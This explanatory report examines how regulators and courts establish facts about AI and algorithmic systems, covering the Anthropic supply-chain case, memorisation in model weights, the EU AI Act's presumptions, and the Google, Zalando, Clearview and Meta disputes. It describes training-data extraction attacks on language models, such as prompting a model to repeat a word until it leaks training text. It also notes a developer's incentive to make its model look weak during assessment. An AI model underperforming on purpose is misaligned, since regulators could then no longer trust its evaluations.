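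Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Whoever replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

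On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

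### One system, two technical questions

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | The same kinds of act, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Technical question | Could Anthropic secretly interfere with the Department's systems, and is there reason to expect it? | Can Anthropic determine what Claude will and won't do, including in later versions? |
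| Answer | It has no access, and there is no reason to expect sabotage | Yes, through training |

Both technical answers are correct, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The statutes explain only part of the difference, though. On free speech, the two courts looked at largely the same events and disagreed about why the Department had acted, a question that does not depend on how Claude works.

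The memo's mistake was to combine a true statement about training with a false one about access. Once Anthropic had disproved the claim about access, the government's retreat from it became evidence against the government in California. MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* reports that the company made a similar argument in Washington. The memo could have said only that Anthropic decides how each new version behaves and that the Department cannot fully check the result. Judge Lin might still have ruled against the government, since the same is true of every supplier of such models, but Anthropic would have had no technical error to cite.

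### Do weights contain personal data?

AI companies' claim that they do not hold the data at issue is strongest for language models. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority supported that claim in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*.

The paper based its argument on how a model handles text. A model works with fragments that are often shorter than a word, so a name may be split across several fragments, none of which refers to anybody. A customer number, by contrast, identifies one person. The authority concluded that storing a model does not amount to processing personal data, so a person can ask for the correction or deletion of what a chatbot says about her, but not of anything in the model itself. It also concluded that unlawful training does not make it unlawful for somebody else to use the finished model.

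The argument about fragments would also apply to a paper file, which is about a person even though no single letter in it refers to anyone. It matters more whether someone can extract the information, and researchers had already shown that this was possible. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that looked copied from its training text. They found that 604 were, and some included names, telephone numbers and email addresses. Two years later Milad Nasr, Carlini and others asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to produce training text instead, and they collected more than 10,000 passages for about $200.

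The Hamburg authority knew that models memorise some text but thought that extracting it would usually take disproportionate effort. That view is hard to maintain when a passage can be extracted for two cents. In the authority's favour, the attackers could not choose whose details they extracted, and OpenAI could block the method once it knew about it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract training data about a person from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or others are reasonably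 likely to use. They should examine the developer's records of how it selected the data and tested the model against known attacks, and a developer without adequate records may be in breach for that reason alone.

An official can investigate whether a particular model's weights contain personal information without settling the general argument about what weights are. One way is to take 1,000 private individuals whose telephone numbers appeared on web pages in the training data and ask the model for each number, with web search switched off. Telephone numbers suit this test because a model cannot guess eleven digits, whereas it could guess that a person called Müller speaks German. If it gives the right number for 12 people, the information came from the weights. If it gives none, the true success rate of this method could still be up to about 3 in 1,000, and a cleverer attack might recover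 more numbers. The official also needs to know what was in the training data, which usually requires inside access.

Italy's case against OpenAI will not settle what remains of the training data in a model's weights. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined the company €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on jurisdiction alone. Even a ruling on the merits would mainly have concerned how OpenAI collected and used the training data.

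### Do weights contain copyrighted works?

In November 2025 two courts answered this question a week apart.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts, only what they have learned from the whole collection, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so they had to be fixed in the weights, even if only as probabilities. German law lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this does not cover a copy that stays in the model. The judgment was not final, and OpenAI said it disagreed and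 was considering its next steps.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, the picture agency Getty sued over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that a model which does not store the works, and never has, is not a copy of them. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

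These rulings disagree about the technology less than they appear to, because Getty accepted in the London case that the model did not store its pictures. That is nearly right. The model's file is roughly 4 gigabytes and its developers trained it on some 2 billion images, which leaves about 2 bytes per image, enough for two letters of the alphabet. But this average can hide exceptions. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data, generated 500 pictures for each, and found 94 near-identical copies, or about one in 3,700 of the images most likely to be memorised.

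The statement that "the model stores the works" is true for only a few of the pictures. GEMA won by showing that the model could output nine particular songs. A claim covering a library of millions of photographs depends on the model storing the works in general, which it does not do.

A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much text from books was memorised by models whose weights are public. They divided each book into passages of 50 fragments and computed the probability that a model would continue the text exactly as the book does. For about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of reproducing the next passage word for word. To reach an even chance over 50 fragments, a model has to give each correct fragment an average probability of 98.6 per cent (0.986 multiplied by itself 50 times is about 0.5). If it gave each one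 50 per cent, already a confident guess, its chance of reproducing the whole passage would be about one in a quadrillion. The researchers found far less memorisation of most other books.

The method gives an official a figure for each work and avoids the argument over whether a tester got the result only by trying thousands of prompts. But it requires the model's probabilities, which a company with a closed model would have to hand over or compute under supervision.

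### When the law presumes the answer

In all these disputes, the authority or the plaintiff had to establish what the system does. The EU's AI Act reverses this for the largest models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

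A common estimate of the number of operations used in training is 6 × the number of weights × the number of text fragments, because each fragment takes about two operations per weight to process and another four to calculate the adjustments. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Officials can check the number of operations from the developer's records much more easily than they can measure capabilities, but it is a rough proxy because a badly run training programme can use a lot of computing power and still produce a mediocre model.

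Article 52 therefore lets the developer contest the result. It works like this:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may submit arguments that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

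The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because a very large number of businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons. Its duties include testing the model for dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, these duties apply even while it considers the developer's arguments.

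Putting the burden on the developer makes sense because it has the model, the test results and the engineers, but the burden also gives it a reason to make its model look weak. If a developer reports that its model solves 40 per cent of a set of programming problems that the leading models mostly solve, the official should ask how hard the developer tried to get a high score, since better prompts, access to tools or a little more training can raise the score considerably. The Commission can use its power to evaluate models to rerun the tests itself.

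No developer appears to have announced that it has used the procedure. One could have tried without announcing it, since the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments it has rejected. Companies probably also have a commercial reason to avoid the procedure. A company that has spent enough to cross the threshold usually wants customers to believe its model is among the best in the world, and an official could compare the company's argument with its launch announcement.

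## Defending the finding on appeal

A developer that fails to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk can go to court, as can any company that disputes an authority's account of its system. The standard of review, meaning how closely judges re-examine that account, varies widely. Some courts hear the whole case again, while others decide only whether the authority's conclusion was reasonable.

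### Who decides the facts

Britain's First-tier Tribunal can review any fact behind the Information Commissioner's notice and replace the notice with its own. In 2021 it cut a fine on Doorstep Dispensaree, a company that supplied medicines to care homes, from £275,000 to £92,000. The Commissioner had believed the company left about 500,000 documents in unlocked containers, but a proper count came to about 74,000.

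Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal also considers a case afresh and may hear evidence that the Privacy Commissioner never saw. An authority can use the new hearing to fill gaps in its first decision, but it has to prove everything again. If its lawyers don't challenge a company's witness, the authority may lose on that witness's evidence, as the British Commissioner did against Clearview in 2023.

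Further appeals mostly concern the law. In Britain, the Upper Tribunal will overturn a lower tribunal's finding of fact only if no reasonable tribunal could have made it. But a company that challenges an Ofcom decision under the Online Safety Act goes straight to the Upper Tribunal, which applies the principles of judicial review. It asks whether Ofcom acted lawfully, rationally and fairly, and does not decide for itself what the company's algorithm does.

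Companies challenge European Commission decisions in the EU's General Court. Its judges check in full whether the Commission got the facts and the law right, but they defer more to its complex economic or technical assessments. In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), a dispute over the information rivals needed to make their servers work with Windows, the court said it would in principle overturn such an assessment only for a manifest error.

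In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. If the Commission found that 24 per cent of the videos shown to its test accounts were about dieting, and concluded that the platform's safeguards therefore vary the feed too little, the judges could check the 24 per cent against the data. The Commission would have more latitude on "too little", because that is a matter of expert judgement.

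An error in a regulator's figures can lead a court to annul a fine. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €1.06 billion fine on the chipmaker Intel, partly because the Commission had extrapolated from a single quarter to a longer period. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024.

The General Court also annulled a €1.49 billion fine over Google's AdSense advertising contracts. In November 2026 Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that the General Court had wrongly demanded contract-by-contract checks (Rijo, 2026, *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine*). The Court of Justice does not have to follow her advice.

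### American courts after Loper Bright

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts review whether a federal agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have examined the relevant data and explained its decision rationally. Judges normally consider only the record the agency had and the reasons it gave when it made the decision. This made it risky for the Department of War's lawyers to change their argument about Anthropic once the case reached court.

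Until 2024 agencies also had an advantage on questions of law. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if it draws on facts within the agency's expertise.

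Courts still defer to agencies on facts after *Loper Bright*, where the majority said that the Administrative Procedure Act itself requires deferential review of agencies' factfinding and policymaking. *Baltimore Gas* (1983) also still applies. In that case, the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise.

American agencies therefore have an extra reason to state the facts separately from the statute's terms. If an agency writes only that a system monitors people, judges will decide for themselves what "monitor" means. The agency can expect deference on a factual finding, such as that the system stores each face with a web address and profile name.

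An agency that has to sue gets no such help. The Federal Trade Commission sued Rite Aid in federal court, where a judge would have weighed both sides' evidence if the company had not settled. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud.

### Google Shopping: how the Commission proved demotion

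Google's search engine uses algorithms, including Panda, that can lower a website's rank in the ordinary results. From 2008, Google showed its own price-comparison results in prominent boxes and did not apply those algorithms to them. Rival comparison sites could appear only as ordinary blue links, which the algorithms could demote.

The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024) records that the Commission objected to Google treating its own service and its rivals' differently, not to its ranking criteria or the promotion of its results as such. Google therefore could not answer the charge by showing that Panda was a sensible filter.

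The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), the ten ordinary results on page one together received about 95 per cent of clicks on ordinary results. The top result received about 35 per cent, and the first result on page two about 1 per cent.

The Commission had evidence that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The result was equally relevant in both places, so it must have lost those clicks because of its position. This counts against a reply Google could have made, that people click on the top result because it is the most relevant.

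The Commission then found that traffic to some rivals had fallen suddenly, by 85 per cent in the UK, up to 92 per cent in Germany and 80 per cent in France. These drops are consistent with the click rates. A site that moved from the top of page one to the top of page two would go from 35 of every 100 clicks to 1, a fall of 97 per cent.

The growth of Google's own service is weaker evidence. Its traffic rose 45-fold in the UK and 35-fold in Germany, but from a low base. In a 2006 internal document, somebody at Google wrote that "Froogle simply doesn't work", using the service's original name. Online shopping also grew over those years, so the service would probably have gained some traffic without the boxes.

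### What Google said the Commission should have compared

Google argued that the boxes improved its search results and that comparison sites had lost ground to merchant platforms such as Amazon. It also said that the Commission had not shown that the boxes diverted traffic from rivals. Google argued that the traffic rivals lost because of its ranking algorithms should not count against it, since the Commission accepted that the algorithms were lawful in themselves. It submitted its own analyses of what would have happened without the boxes.

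These invented figures for one rival's monthly clicks from Google show why the choice of comparison matters:

| | Google shows no boxes | Google shows boxes for its own service |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms do not demote the rival | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Algorithms demote the rival | 20,000 | 15,000 |

If Google removes the boxes but keeps the demotion, the rival gains 5,000 clicks. If it removes both, the rival gains 85,000. The General Court in 2021 and the Court of Justice in 2024 held that the comparison had to remove both practices, because the abuse, as the Commission had defined it, consisted of the two together. If the Commission had accused Google only of showing the boxes, 5,000 would have been the relevant figure.

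The Commission did not have to calculate such a figure itself. Clifford Chance's *EU Court of Justice Judgment in the Google Shopping Case* (2024) explains that authorities have no general duty to prove causation in abuse of dominance cases by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the conduct. They may rely on other evidence, such as the click rates and sudden drops the Commission used.

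Google's argument still had some force. It complied with the decision by letting rivals bid for places in the boxes, but its ranking algorithms kept demoting websites. So even Google's compliance would not have restored some of the traffic that rivals had lost from ordinary results. That did not make the conduct lawful, but it would matter to a rival suing for damages.

The General Court annulled one of the Commission's findings, that the money Google earned from its comparison service strengthened its search engine and so possibly harmed competition in general search. The Commission had much thinner evidence for this finding, and the court left the fine unchanged. The final judgment came on 10 September 2024, nearly 14 years after the Commission opened the case.

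### Zalando: how many people saw outside sellers' products

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves a question open. In EU competition cases such as Google Shopping, the authority bears it. A presumption can shift it to the company. Once the authority has proved one fact, the court treats another as established unless the company proves otherwise.

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and lets outside sellers offer goods on its site through a Partner Programme. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users applies to online platforms. Zalando's own sales do not make it a platform, because the Act deals with information that other people supply. Zalando and the European Commission therefore argued about how many visitors had seen outside sellers' information.

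Zalando reported that about 83.3 million people used its site each month, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025). In April 2023 the Commission used this total to designate it a very large online platform. Zalando told the court that only about 30 million people counted. It says on its website that partners' products reach 27 million people.

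Zalando based the figure it gave the court on the value of partners' sales. According to its website, its own retail business makes up more than 60 per cent of sales. If partners account for 37 per cent of sales, the same share of 83.3 million visitors is about 31 million.

But the Act counts people who are exposed to information, whether or not they buy anything. Suppose that 37 per cent of the products on display come from partners and that visitors look at products at random. If each visitor looks at one product, 31 million people see a partner's product. If each looks at two, about 60 per cent (1 − 0.63²) see at least one partner's product. That is 50 million people, which is over the threshold. Real visitors do not choose at random, and some may look only at Zalando's own stock, but the true number would be 31 million only if most of them did.

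The General Court dismissed Zalando's case on 3 September 2025. *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen partners' information from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as exposed. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, they shared one page with the same text and pictures, and customers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size.

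The Commission had to prove that the Partner Programme was an online platform and that the site had more than 45 million users. It proved the user count with Zalando's own figure. Zalando then had to prove how many of those users to subtract. The judges allowed it to count only the people exposed to partners' information if it had a reliable way to do so, according to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025).

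Zalando also complained that the Act prescribes no counting method, so some platforms reported visitors and others reported logged-in customers. The judges answered that each company must choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. Platforms' figures are therefore hard to compare, but that does not help Zalando, because its sales-based method measured the wrong thing.

Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. It argues, among other things, that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds. Peers recorded the appeal as still pending on 18 October 2026. Amazon has also appealed after losing a challenge to its own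 designation.

Zalando has a point about the presumption, because the Act does not say that every visitor to a mixed site counts as exposed. But only Zalando could count which pages its servers sent to each visitor. If the burden of proof had stayed with the Commission, Zalando would have had a reason not to count. The ruling gives companies in its position a reason to keep records if they expect the count to favour them.

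The court found that the Commission could treat 83 million people as having seen partners' products, not that they had actually seen them. An authority that wins on a presumption should describe its finding as a presumption, because the company may later produce a reliable count.

The Commission must also follow the rules when it counts users itself. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* reports that on 10 September 2025, Meta and TikTok won a challenge to the fees they pay for supervision under the Act. The Commission had set out its method, including how it counted users, in the wrong kind of legal act.

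### Presumptions written into the law

Lawmakers can avoid Zalando's objection by putting the presumption in the statute, as the AI Act does for the largest models. The EU's Digital Markets Act likewise presumes that a digital company is a "gatekeeper", with extra duties, if its size and its numbers of users and business customers pass fixed thresholds.

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, met the thresholds but argued that it was not a gatekeeper, partly because its market value came mainly from its business in China. The General Court rejected its challenge in July 2024. It held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*. At the appeal hearing in May 2026, ByteDance said that this standard effectively forced it to prove that TikTok was not dominant, Courthouse News reports.

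In October 2026 Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal. On his reading, the company must submit all its arguments with its notification to the Commission, and the Commission must open a market investigation if those arguments are compelling. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, objects that this reverses ordinary competition law, in which the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can produce new evidence in court.

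His objection is strongest on timing. A company can reasonably be expected to know how many users it has, but arguments about its market position may need evidence from competitors, which it cannot easily collect in the two months it has to notify. A presumption is fairest when the company can rebut it from its own records. The GDPR similarly requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. In December 2023 the CJEU relied on that rule in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, holding that the agency had to prove its security was adequate.

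### The main disputes compared

| Company | Its objection | Forum | Standard of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview | It does not monitor anybody | First-tier Tribunal, 2023 | Facts and law afresh | Clearview won because its clients were foreign state bodies or their contractors |
| Clearview | The same | Upper Tribunal, 2025 | Errors of law | The Commissioner won; Clearview appealed |
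| Bunnings | It never collected the faces it deleted at once | Administrative Review Tribunal, 2026 | Facts and law afresh | Bunnings lost on collection but won on consent |
| SCHUFA | The bank makes the decision | CJEU, 2023 | Law only, on the national court's facts | The score is a decision if the lender draws strongly on it |
| SCHUFA | The same | Wiesbaden court, 2025 | Facts and law | SCHUFA lost; the court allowed an appeal |
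| Google | Its boxes did not divert rivals' traffic | General Court, 2021 | Facts and law in full; complex assessments for manifest error | The Commission won on comparison shopping but lost on general search |
| Google | The Commission used the wrong comparison | Court of Justice, 2024 | Errors of law | The Commission won |
| Zalando | Only about 30 million people saw partners' information | General Court, 2025 | Facts and law in full; complex assessments for manifest error | The Commission won; Zalando's appeal is pending |
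| Anthropic | It cannot reach or alter deployed models | California district court, 2026 | Arbitrary action, on the Department's record; law afresh | Anthropic won |
| Anthropic | The same | D.C. Circuit, 2026 | Arbitrary action and support in the record; law afresh | The government won; Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

These cases were chosen because they are informative, so the win rate among them doesn't show how often authorities or companies are right. When a company accepts a decision or settles, as Ally and Rite Aid did, there is no judgment to count.

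### What a finding needs in order to survive

The Commission could have proved Zalando's number instead of relying on a presumption. It could have requested the records of a random sample of visitors and written a finding like this one, with invented results:

In March 2023, Zalando recorded 83.3 million visitors in the EU. The Commission drew 10,000 of them at random from the server logs and examined every page they opened. Of these visitors, 7,000 opened at least one page that only an outside seller had supplied. This gives an estimate of 58 million such visitors across the EU that month, with a margin of error of about 0.8 million.

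The date matters because Zalando may since have redesigned its pages. The finding would still be true of March 2023, but the Commission could not extend it to other months without evidence. Doing so would repeat the kind of mistake it made with Intel. For software that changes often, the official should also record the version.

The method has to be clear enough for the company's engineers to repeat. In this case they would need to know how the Commission drew the sample and which pages it counted. Because the Commission excluded pages that Zalando shared with its partners, the company could not defeat the finding by arguing that those pages contained its own information.

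The margin of error has to leave the result on the right side of the legal threshold. If the Commission had sampled only 100 visitors and found that 60 had seen a partner's page, its estimate would have been 50 million, give or take about 8 million, so the true number could have been below the 45 million threshold.

A small margin of error does not rule out overcounting. One person who uses a phone and a laptop may appear in the logs as two visitors. If the logs counted each person 1.3 times on average, the 58 million visitors would be about 45 million people, and the finding would be in doubt. The official should therefore estimate the double counting, perhaps using data on customers who log in on several devices, and remove automated visits.

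Finally, the authority should answer each objection in the company's reply. It can quote the objection, say whether it accepts it, and cite the evidence. If the company is right about something, the authority should correct the finding. In the Google decision, the Commission dealt separately with Google's objections to its legal test and with Google's claim that its conduct was necessary or benefited consumers.

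The authority also needs a complete file to support these answers. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had not properly recorded its meetings and calls with other companies. Qualcomm therefore had no notes of them to use in its defence, and the Commission could not show that such notes would have made no difference.

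## Orders that can be carried out and checked

Even if a regulator's findings survive an appeal, its order may achieve nothing if the company says it cannot carry it out. Clearview has made this argument in Canada since November 2020, and several courts have now considered it.

### Clearview's claim that it cannot find Canadians

In their February 2021 report, the four Canadian privacy commissioners recommended that Clearview stop collecting images and face templates from people in Canada and delete those it had. Clearview replied in May that this was impossible, because nobody can tell "merely from photographs" whether a person was in Canada or lives there.

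A year earlier, Clearview had described similar measures for Illinois to a federal court there, while trying to avoid an injunction under the state's biometric privacy law. The Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Order P21-08* quotes the filing. Clearview had blocked searches of all photographs with location data from Illinois. It would no longer compute templates from images whose metadata linked them to the state, images on servers with Illinois internet addresses, or images from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. It was also setting up a way for people to opt out.

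In September 2021 the commissioners of Alberta and British Columbia asked why Clearview could not do for their provinces what it had done for Illinois. Clearview answered that the Illinois measures were a "very imperfect proxy", because location data shows where somebody took a picture, not where the people in it live. Clearview also wrote in its letter that the keyword filter looked for "Chicago" in the photograph, although the court filing said the filter looked in the web address.

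Clearview is right that it cannot find everyone from British Columbia. Only about 2 per cent of the images it checked in 2022 had location data. If 10 million of its images showed people from the province, location data would identify about 200,000 of them at that rate. Searching web addresses for "Vancouver" would find some more, but the filters would probably all miss an ordinary portrait on a social network.

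This does not justify doing nothing. While asking the commissioners to suspend their investigation, Clearview said it was willing to limit "the images that it is able to identify as Canadian". It can use more than the photographs to do this, because its crawlers also save captions and links to profiles, which often name a town. Reading profiles to find out where people live would mean analysing their data further, and a commissioner would have to decide whether that was worthwhile. Deleting a non-Canadian by mistake matters less than missing a Canadian, since a tourist photographed in Vancouver loses nothing if Clearview deletes the picture.

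Both commissioners issued orders in December 2021. In the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Order P2021-12* (2021), Jill Clayton wrote that nothing prevented her from also ordering the use of a "very imperfect proxy". She ordered Clearview to stop collecting Albertans' images and delete those it had, said it should comply by taking good faith steps similar to those in Illinois, and gave it 50 days to report. In British Columbia, Michael McEvoy concluded that Clearview's compliance was "not a question of cannot but rather will not". He ordered the company to make "best efforts" and to send written evidence of compliance within six weeks.

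Clearview challenged both orders. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), it argued before the Court of Appeal for British Columbia that "best efforts" was too vague, because McEvoy had not said that the Illinois measures would be enough. The judges disagreed, saying that privacy orders routinely use the phrase and that Clearview had never explained why it could not copy the measures. McEvoy could therefore reasonably make an order that forced the company to discuss with him what it could do.

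Clearview still had a point about the drafting of McEvoy's order. He expected the Illinois safeguards "at the very least", but said so in his reasons, not in the order itself. Clayton's order is clearer about what will satisfy her. According to Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*, Alberta's Court of King's Bench found in May 2025 that her order was clear, specific and capable of being implemented. The same judge struck down part of Alberta's privacy regulation as too broad, but this did not help Clearview, because the law separately requires a reasonable purpose for collecting people's data.

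The Canadian cases involving Clearview are not final. The *Judicial Reviews* page of Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner lists an appeal hearing for 9 October 2026. Clearview has also asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the British Columbia case. The court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) shows that the company filed its last written argument on 1 June, with no decision by early June. In Quebec, Clearview's challenge had produced only a partial sealing order, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*.

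A better order would list the measures. It could tell Clearview to delete every image whose location data places it in the province, every image whose caption or web address contains a place name on an attached list, and every image matching a photograph that a resident submits. It could also require Clearview to report how many images it deleted in each group. The authority could check the collection part by posting pictures of volunteers on public pages, half of them with location data from the province and half without. If Clearview's searches later found many of the pictures without location data and none of those with it, the filter would be working. If they found none of the pictures, the crawlers might not have reached the pages.

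### What Illinois obtained

Clearview agreed to more in Illinois when it settled a lawsuit by the ACLU and other groups. The court signed the consent order on 11 May 2022, according to the ACLU. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* requires Clearview to filter photographs with Illinois location data out of its search results for five years, until May 2027. The agreement does not mention the filters for server addresses and keywords that Clearview described in 2020. It lets Clearview keep the photographs as long as it does not use them.

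The opt-out is more accurate because residents say where they live, so Clearview doesn't need to work it out. A resident uploads a photograph, and Clearview uses it to block search results that show the same face and, as far as it can, to avoid collecting more. But people have to give a photograph to the company they object to, and they have to know that the opt-out exists. Clearview paid $50,000 for online advertisements about it, or less than half a cent for each of the state's roughly 12.5 million residents.

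### Meta's housing advertisements: an order in numbers

A requirement to use "best efforts" leaves open how much a company has to improve. The US Department of Justice alleged that the advertising system of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, discriminated in housing, partly through the software that chooses who sees an advertisement. The Department and Meta settled the case in June 2022 and later agreed on exact targets.

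An advertiser first selects an eligible audience, such as adults in Chicago. Whenever one of them opens the app, the software holds an auction among advertisements, valuing each largely by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that this person will respond. Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click to advertise a flat, and the software estimates a 2 per cent chance that a woman will click and a 1.6 per cent chance that a man will. The advertisement is worth 20 cents in auctions for women and 16 cents in auctions for men. If the rival advertisement is always worth 18 cents, the software shows the flat only to women, although the landlord selected both women and men. Real auctions have many different rivals, so the skew is usually smaller.

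Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in 2019 that such skews occur in practice. They bought Facebook advertisements for various jobs and targeted them all at the same broad audience. The people reached were 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier advertisements and about 75 per cent Black for taxi company advertisements.

Meta built the Variance Reduction System to correct this. After enough people have seen a housing advertisement, the system compares the mix of people who saw it with the mix in the eligible audience. It estimates race from surnames and addresses, using the same kind of proxy the CFPB used for car loans, and adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals' privacy. It then adjusts the advertisement's value in later auctions and keeps measuring. In the example, raising the value by 15 per cent in auctions likely to reach men would bring it to 18.4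 cents, enough to win.

Variance here means the gap between the mix of people eligible to see an advertisement and the mix of its views. If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience and 58 per cent of the views, the variance is 8 per cent. By the end of 2023 Meta had to keep the variance at 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements by sex and for 81.0 per cent by estimated race or ethnicity. Out of 10,000 advertisements, up to 830 could exceed that limit by any amount for sex, and up to 1,900 for race or ethnicity. Some tolerance is necessary, because the mix for an advertisement with 300 views can differ by about 6 points through chance.

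The consulting firm Guidehouse verified the figures as an independent reviewer. Meta had to give it whatever information it needed, and a court could settle disputes about access. Guidehouse reported that Meta met the targets.

The targets made compliance easy to judge, but they partly measured the wrong thing. Basileal Imana and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the settlement counts views instead of people. If 500 women see an advertisement for a flat once each and 50 men see it ten times each, the variance is zero. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing the advertisement to fewer women instead of more men. The researchers bought advertisements to test the system and found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw an advertisement on the same budget. They also tried another method, which reached more people in every group at a lower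 cost.

Meta's duties to meet the targets and to open its figures to Guidehouse ended with the agreement in June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the federal government now gives low priority to unintentional discrimination. Researchers need only an ordinary advertiser's account to repeat the tests by Imana and colleagues, but they cannot see the results for all of Meta's housing advertisements, as Guidehouse could.

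### Deleting a model

Some orders require a company to destroy a model because it trained the model on data it should not have used. An early example is the FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition software that it sold to other businesses, and had kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The order required Everalbum to delete the photographs from closed accounts, the face templates it had computed without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

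A sworn statement gives the company a strong reason to be honest, but it does not show an official which files the company deleted. Before the company deletes anything, the official should ask for a list of every model and the data used to build it, with a checksum of each weights file. The list should include backups and copies that customers or suppliers hold. The FTC's 2023 order against Rite Aid covered some such copies by requiring the company to tell third parties to delete images from its facial recognition system and any algorithms they had built from those images.

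With facial recognition, the official can also test whether the company has replaced the model. Two separately trained models compute quite different lists of numbers, called templates, from the same face. If the official keeps the old model's templates for 100 test faces, and the new product produces nearly the same ones, the company has probably not replaced the model.

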